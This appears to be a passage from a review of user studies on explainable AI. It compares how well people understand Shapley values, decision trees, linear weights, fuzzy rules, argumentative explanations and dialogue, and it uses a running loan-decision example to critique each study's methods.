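| Group | Shapley values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot explains the limits and adds a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

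The chatbot users seem to have learned the limits of the explanations, rather than just to answer "cannot tell" more often. About three-quarters of their own questions went beyond the explanation they were shown, which might have led them to overuse that answer. But overusing it should have lowered their accuracy on questions the explanation could answer. With Shapley values, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% without the chatbot to 80.4% with the full version.

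They may not have needed a conversation to learn this. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and no group spent that time reading something instead, such as a printed list of common misreadings. Adding such a list to its letters would cost a bank far less than providing a chatbot. The test also came straight after the conversation, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. Even with the full chatbot, people got more than a third of the "cannot tell" questions wrong.

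Another limit is that the answer key treats the inputs with the largest Shapley values as those with the biggest impact on the applicant's score, but an input can have a large Shapley value without being able to change the result. Someone could therefore read the chart as the researchers intended and still misunderstand the network.

Xuan and colleagues recommend adding "cannot tell" questions to existing tests of understanding. A bank could show its officers the Shapley values for the small loan network's refusal of our applicant, which were 0.46 for debts and 0.08 each for income and time in the job. It could then ask whether she would get the loan if her time in the job rose to 5 years and nothing else changed. The network would still refuse her, but an officer can't tell that from the three values. An officer who confidently answers "no, because the job only scored 0.08" predicts the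 decision correctly, but for an invalid reason.

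## Comparing how well people understand rules, weights, fuzzy terms and arguments

A bank could explain its neural network to loan officers with a decision tree, a list of weights to multiply and add, rules with words such as "high", or arguments for and against approval. A prediction test can compare these forms only if the explanations are equally faithful, because less accurate explanations lower people's scores, as Baer and colleagues showed.

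### Trees against weights, on mushrooms and wine

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared decision trees with linear weights as explanations in an experiment with 340 people. They trained one neural network to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and another to tell good wine from poor. Each network used six inputs, such as a wine's alcohol and pH. Both kinds of explanation were surrogates for the networks. The trees had two or three levels of tests, and the linear formulas had three or six weights.

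One group saw the tree, one saw the weights, and one saw one or the other at random. Everyone first made 40 predictions and learned the network's answer after each. They could see the explanation for some of these predictions and had to remember it for the others. In another 40 trials, they changed one input to try to change the network's output.

Each of the two outputs occurred in half the cases, so guessing would score 50% on the predictions. The researchers chose the cases so that each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of them. Someone who applied an explanation perfectly would therefore score 90%.

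| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, predict with the explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine, predict with the explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine, change the output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Neither of the two forms did better overall. Bin Rawshan and colleagues reported pairwise differences only when the p-value was below 0.005. They reported none between the two forms for mushrooms with the explanation hidden, for wine with the explanation visible, or for changing the output on mushrooms.

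### Remembering a tree

Their explanation is partly about memory. When the tree was hidden, its users' accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. People who had been given the weights did about as well after the weights were hidden.

Earlier interviews with 24 students suggest why. Students with a tree started at the top and compared each value with the limit there. When working from memory, some recalled the wrong input or limit. Some students with weights estimated the whole sum, but others ignored the numbers and remembered only which answer each input supported, which takes far less memory.

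Bin Rawshan and colleagues built this idea into a computer model of a reader. Each remembered item has an activation

$$A = \ln\Big(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\Big) - m + \varepsilon,$$

where $t_j$ is the time since the reader's $j$-th use of the item, $m$ counts mismatches with what the reader is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The reader recalls the item only if $A$ is above a threshold, so recent and frequent use helps.

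Following a three-level tree from memory requires recalling ten items in this model: an input, a limit and a branch at each level, then the label at the end. If each recall succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the reader would complete the path only 60% of the time. By contrast, a reader who forgets one of six weights can still add up the other five.

The simulated readers' prediction scores correlated with the real ones at 0.91 and differed from them by about 1.8 percentage points. Because the researchers had fitted the model to each participant's own answers, this match shows only that the memory account can produce these results. People may have reasoned in some other way. The experiment also had no control group without explanations. Participants learned the right answer after every prediction, so some of their success with the explanation hidden may have come from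 the examples alone.

### The shape of the data

Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees did better on mushrooms because the mushroom tree had two fewer end points than the wine tree and the relationships in the mushroom data were less linear. A single weight for each input fits less linear relationships less well.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the weights and the tree each agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown. The weights may have been harder to apply, for instance if many of the sums were close to zero, where a rough estimate easily gets the sign wrong. One student in the interviews had this difficulty. Tree size seems a weaker explanation, since the researchers varied the complexity of the explanations and found no significant effect. But the study used only two datasets, which differ in many ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

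### A correct reading that scores as a mistake

The low scores for changing the wine output need more careful interpretation because the researchers checked each altered case against the network, not the explanation, and the 90% agreement applied only to the original cases.

Suppose the bank's surrogate tree sets the debt limit at 40% of income, but the network approves applicants only at 37% or below. A loan officer is asked to make the smallest change that would get our applicant her loan, and cuts her debts from 45% to 39%. The officer has read the tree correctly, but the network still rejects the applicant, so the answer counts as wrong.

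Something like this probably happened with the wine. Participants in the interview study were told to change an input as little as possible, and in the main experiment the tree's users made smaller changes. In the simulations, changes that went further past the limit succeeded more often. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that the explanations' boundaries differed substantially from the networks'. The 26.8% therefore measures the tree's errors as well as its readers' understanding. The result is still a warning for banks that base advice on a surrogate, because an applicant who follows the advice can be refused whether the tree was wrong or the reader misunderstood it.

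The scores also cover only people who passed a short check on whether they could read the display. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed it, nearly half of everyone who tried. A bank can train its officers until they pass such a check, but it has to send letters even to applicants who would fail it. If more people failed on one form than on the other, the remaining groups would also differ in ability, which would make the comparison less fair.

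### Why earlier comparisons disagree

Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed. They report that the rules in the original Anchors study made people's predictions more precise and less effortful on some tasks, while *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that LIME's weights helped prediction more than rules did, with no clear winner on counterfactual questions. Another experiment, in which people edited texts, favoured weights. A large comparison favoured decision trees over logistic regression.

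These results can all be correct, because the tests measure different things. Precision is the share of correct answers among the predictions people choose to make. With a rule such as "if debts are over 40% and income is under 35 thousand, the system refuses", an officer can predict only when the rule applies, and so can make few predictions with high precision. Weights give the officer some basis for a prediction about every applicant. If the test requires a prediction for every applicant, the officer with the rule has to guess whenever it doesn't apply.

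The explanations also differ in scope. Anchors and LIME produce a new explanation for each case, whereas the trees and weights for wine and mushrooms described the whole network. Learning one tree over 40 trials is a different task from reading a new rule each time.

Results can also be confusing because experiments often compare each form with no explanation rather than with the other form. Suppose weights raise accuracy by 10 points and rules by 5, each measured against its own control group with a margin of error of 8 points. Only the weights have a clear benefit, but the difference between the two gains is 5 points with a margin of about 11, so the results do not establish that weights are better than rules.

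### Film reviews and the explanations people prefer

In other comparisons, people say what they think of the explanations. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024), 42 people read film reviews and gave their own opinion on whether each was positive or negative. Some reviews came with words or rules that explained a classifier's answer. The participants never predicted that answer, so the study did not measure understanding.

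The study also measured how quickly people answered, which the researchers treated as a measure of usefulness. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and chose the explanation they found most trustworthy.

| Explanation | Form | Satisfaction | Chosen as most trustworthy (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weights for the whole classifier | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | Rules for the whole classifier | 2.96 | 9 |
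| Anchors | Rule for one kind of case | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | Weights for one review | 2.55 | 2 |

Rules tended to speed people up more than weights did, and Cesarini and colleagues call Anchors the most useful of the four methods. Anchors was also the method that the fewest people picked as their most trusted. But speed is weak evidence of usefulness, because an explanation can also save time by leading people quickly to a wrong answer.

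Judging by their comments, people seem to have trusted explanations whose words sounded right for a film review. This kind of plausibility would favour a general list of words such as "boring" and "excellent" over an odd phrase that decided the result for one review. A loan applicant might likewise trust a letter that cites her debts more than one that cites her postcode, even if the postcode decided her case.

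In the same study, weights had higher fidelity than rules. The logistic regression matched the classifier on at least 99% of reviews, while the tree's agreement fell from 88% with a vocabulary of 10 words to 76% with 10,000. But the classifier was itself linear, which gave the linear surrogate an advantage. The tree might have had higher fidelity to a classifier made of rules, so the result supports matching the surrogate to the system rather than preferring weights in general.

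### Fuzzy words still need a prediction test

Neither Bin Rawshan and colleagues nor Cesarini and colleagues included fuzzy rules, and Tekin's study did not test its explanations on readers. It is therefore still an assumption that people find "debt is high" more appealing than "debt is above 42.3%", and a prediction test could easily contradict it.

The difficulty arises as soon as two applicants fit the same words. With the bank's three fuzzy rules and the weighted average, we can count a word as true if its degree is at least 0.5.

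| | Our applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 45% of income | 48% of income |
| Income | 30 thousand | 28 thousand |
| Time in job | 3 years | 3 years |
| Words | Debt high, income low, job long | Debt high, income low, job long |
| Weighted average | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

An officer who sees only the words has to make the same prediction for both applicants, so one prediction must be wrong. The strongest rule doesn't help either, because it is the refusal rule in both cases. Tests of fuzzy explanations should include pairs like this. Otherwise, most test cases might be so clear that the words are enough to predict correctly, and the explanation would look better than it is.

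With the curves and the averaging formula, the officer could get both cases right, but only by doing the arithmetic. A fair test would give some officers the words alone and others the words with the curves, and record how long each group took. It would also have to include an explanation of how the system combines its rules.

### Doctors rate arguments they would not use

Several studies examine argumentative explanations, but they use the word "argument" for very different things. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians rated explanations for ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting, and a seizure with psychological causes.

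The explanations were template sentences with two facts filled in for each claim. The first kind gave facts in favour of the diagnosis, the second described what would have led to each of the other diagnoses, and the third gave facts that ruled those diagnoses out. The bank's explanation of the first kind might be "because her debts are heavy and her income is low, she is most likely to default". These sentences give reasons, but the diagnosis came from a Bayesian network rather than an argumentation framework. The network links risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities.

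Of the three kinds of explanation, the physicians found the facts in favour the most comprehensible and plausible, but most would not have used any of the three to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations and predictions were, and that the explanations took the same form however difficult the case was.

These are opinions, and the study did not test whether the physicians could predict the network's diagnoses. The physicians also gave low ratings to computer-written explanations that ruled out other diagnoses, even though their own explanations often did so. They may have cared less about the form of an explanation than about whether its facts were specific enough to the patient.

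Another weakness of the high ratings for facts in favour is that the researchers changed some of the facts LIME chose. If the experts had not listed a fact as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-ranked one from the experts' list. This makes the explanation more plausible and possibly less faithful. If the network had relied on something absurd, the physicians would not have seen it. Similarly, a bank would get better ratings if it replaced "postcode" with "debts" because its officers expected debts.

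### Asking a robot why it is offline

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, tested what people had learned from explanations. In their scenario, a household robot can't connect to the internet, although its app shows it as connected. Of the 97 participants, 49 read a single explanation computed from what the researchers assumed participants already knew. The other 48 could choose objections and follow-up questions, and the robot replied with further arguments.

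Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about what had gone wrong.

| Group | People | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

With four options per question, random guessing would average 1 correct answer. The group with one explanation scored well below that, so they must have been drawn to particular wrong answers. The scenario contains misleading clues, such as a flashing light that suggests the internet port is in use but means the battery is low. People who couldn't ask about the light had good reason to believe the port was in use.

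Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that people understand more from a dialogue than from a single explanation. The gain is large, but the test can't separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of extra information. A third group that read all the robot's replies as a plain list would have helped separate the two. If that group had also scored about 2.6, the gain would have come from the extra information rather than the exchange of arguments.

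The 11 people who asked only one question averaged 1.18, which is close to guessing, though the researchers also take this group as a sign that even minimal dialogue helps. The people who asked more questions scored far better, but they chose to continue and may have been more interested or more careful from the start. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $2 for correct answers, which gave the careful ones another reason to keep asking.

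A good score here shows only that people knew why this robot was offline, because the questions did not ask what it would do in a new situation. Similarly, the bank's applicant might be able to repeat that her debts and income led to the refusal, but may not know what would happen with debts of 35%.

The same paper also reports simulations without people. It approximates understanding by the overlap between what the system believes and what a simulated reader believes:

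$$\Sigma = a\,\frac{2\,|K_E \cap K_R|}{|K_E|+|K_R|} + (1-a)\,\frac{2\,|B_E \cap B_R|}{|B_E|+|B_R|}.$$

$K_R$ and $K_E$ are the statements that the system and the reader hold, $B_R$ and $B_E$ are the basic facts that follow from them, and $a$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. If the bank's system held four statements, the reader held three, and they shared two, the first fraction would be 4/7, or 0.57. In 62 of 64 settings, dialogue increased the overlap more than a single explanation did. But the simulated reader accepts the system's statements and drops any belief that conflicts with them. Real readers misread and forget, so the simulations can't replace the experiment.

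### Finding the step where two answers part

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting disagreement among language models. For each problem, four models wrote a total of 12 chains of thought. The first format was a graph, made by a program that merged equivalent steps and marked how many chains contained each one. The second was the 12 original chains with a count of votes for each answer, and the third was a transcript of models debating the question.

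Eighteen students each examined two problems per format. They had to find the central step behind the majority answer and the step where the reasoning for a different answer diverged.

| | Graph | Votes and original chains | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps found | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Median minutes per problem | 3.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Median effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

Accuracy was practically the same across the formats. If each format accounts for 72 answers (18 students, two problems, two steps), the difference between 82% and 79% is two answers. Students worked faster with the graph, and 14 of the 18 said they would prefer it in future.

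The accuracy score measures whether the students understood the text or graph they saw, while the effort ratings and preferences record their opinions. None of these measures shows whether the students understood the models. The students did not predict how a model would answer another question, and a chain of thought can leave out what influenced the answer.

A language model extracts the graph's steps from the chains, which can introduce further errors. When people checked 90 extracted steps, they judged 64% to be fully grounded in the original text, 32% partly and 3% not at all. The number beside a step shows how much the chains agree on it, but Parulekar and colleagues warn that this agreement does not verify the step. If 10 of 12 chains state that an applicant's debts are heavy, all 10 could have made the same mistake.

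Their graph links steps to the premises that support them but does not use attacks to calculate which answer wins, so it is closer to a map of several lines of reasoning than to the bank's argumentation framework, where the contract argument defeats the job argument. Evidence that people can read one of these displays quickly does not show that they can work out the result of the other.

### One decision rule in three forms

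None of these experiments compared rules, weights, fuzzy words and arguments on one task. Researchers could compare three of these forms on the small loan network, because each of the three can describe the network's decisions exactly.

| Form | What the loan officer reads |
|---|---|
| Rule | Refuse if debts are over 40% of income, unless the applicant has at least 5 years in the job and earns at least 35 thousand. |
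| Weights | Add 2 for debts over 40%, add 1 for income under 35 thousand, and subtract 1 for at least 5 years in the job. Refuse if the total is above 1. |
| Arguments | Debts over 40% are a reason to refuse. At least 5 years in the job defeats that reason. Income under 35 thousand defeats the argument from the job. |

Our applicant has heavy debts, a low income and a short time in her job. Her total is 3, so the weights give a refusal, as do the rule and the arguments. All three forms agree with the network on all eight kinds of applicant, so if officers with one form predicted better than officers with another, greater faithfulness could not be the reason. Officers could also try to change a decision without the problem that affected the wine trees, because each explanation has the same boundary as the network.

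Such a test would still favour simple systems. Suppose a network approves only people with low debts and a long time in their job, or high debts and a short time. One weight per input can't describe that network exactly, so testing rules against weights would also mean testing a faithful explanation against an unfaithful one.

Fuzzy words need a separate test because in the small network an applicant's debts either exceed 40% or don't, so "high" could only be another name for "over 40%". That test would need a system with gradual boundaries, such as the bank's fuzzy rules, and applicants close enough to those boundaries for the exact degrees to matter.
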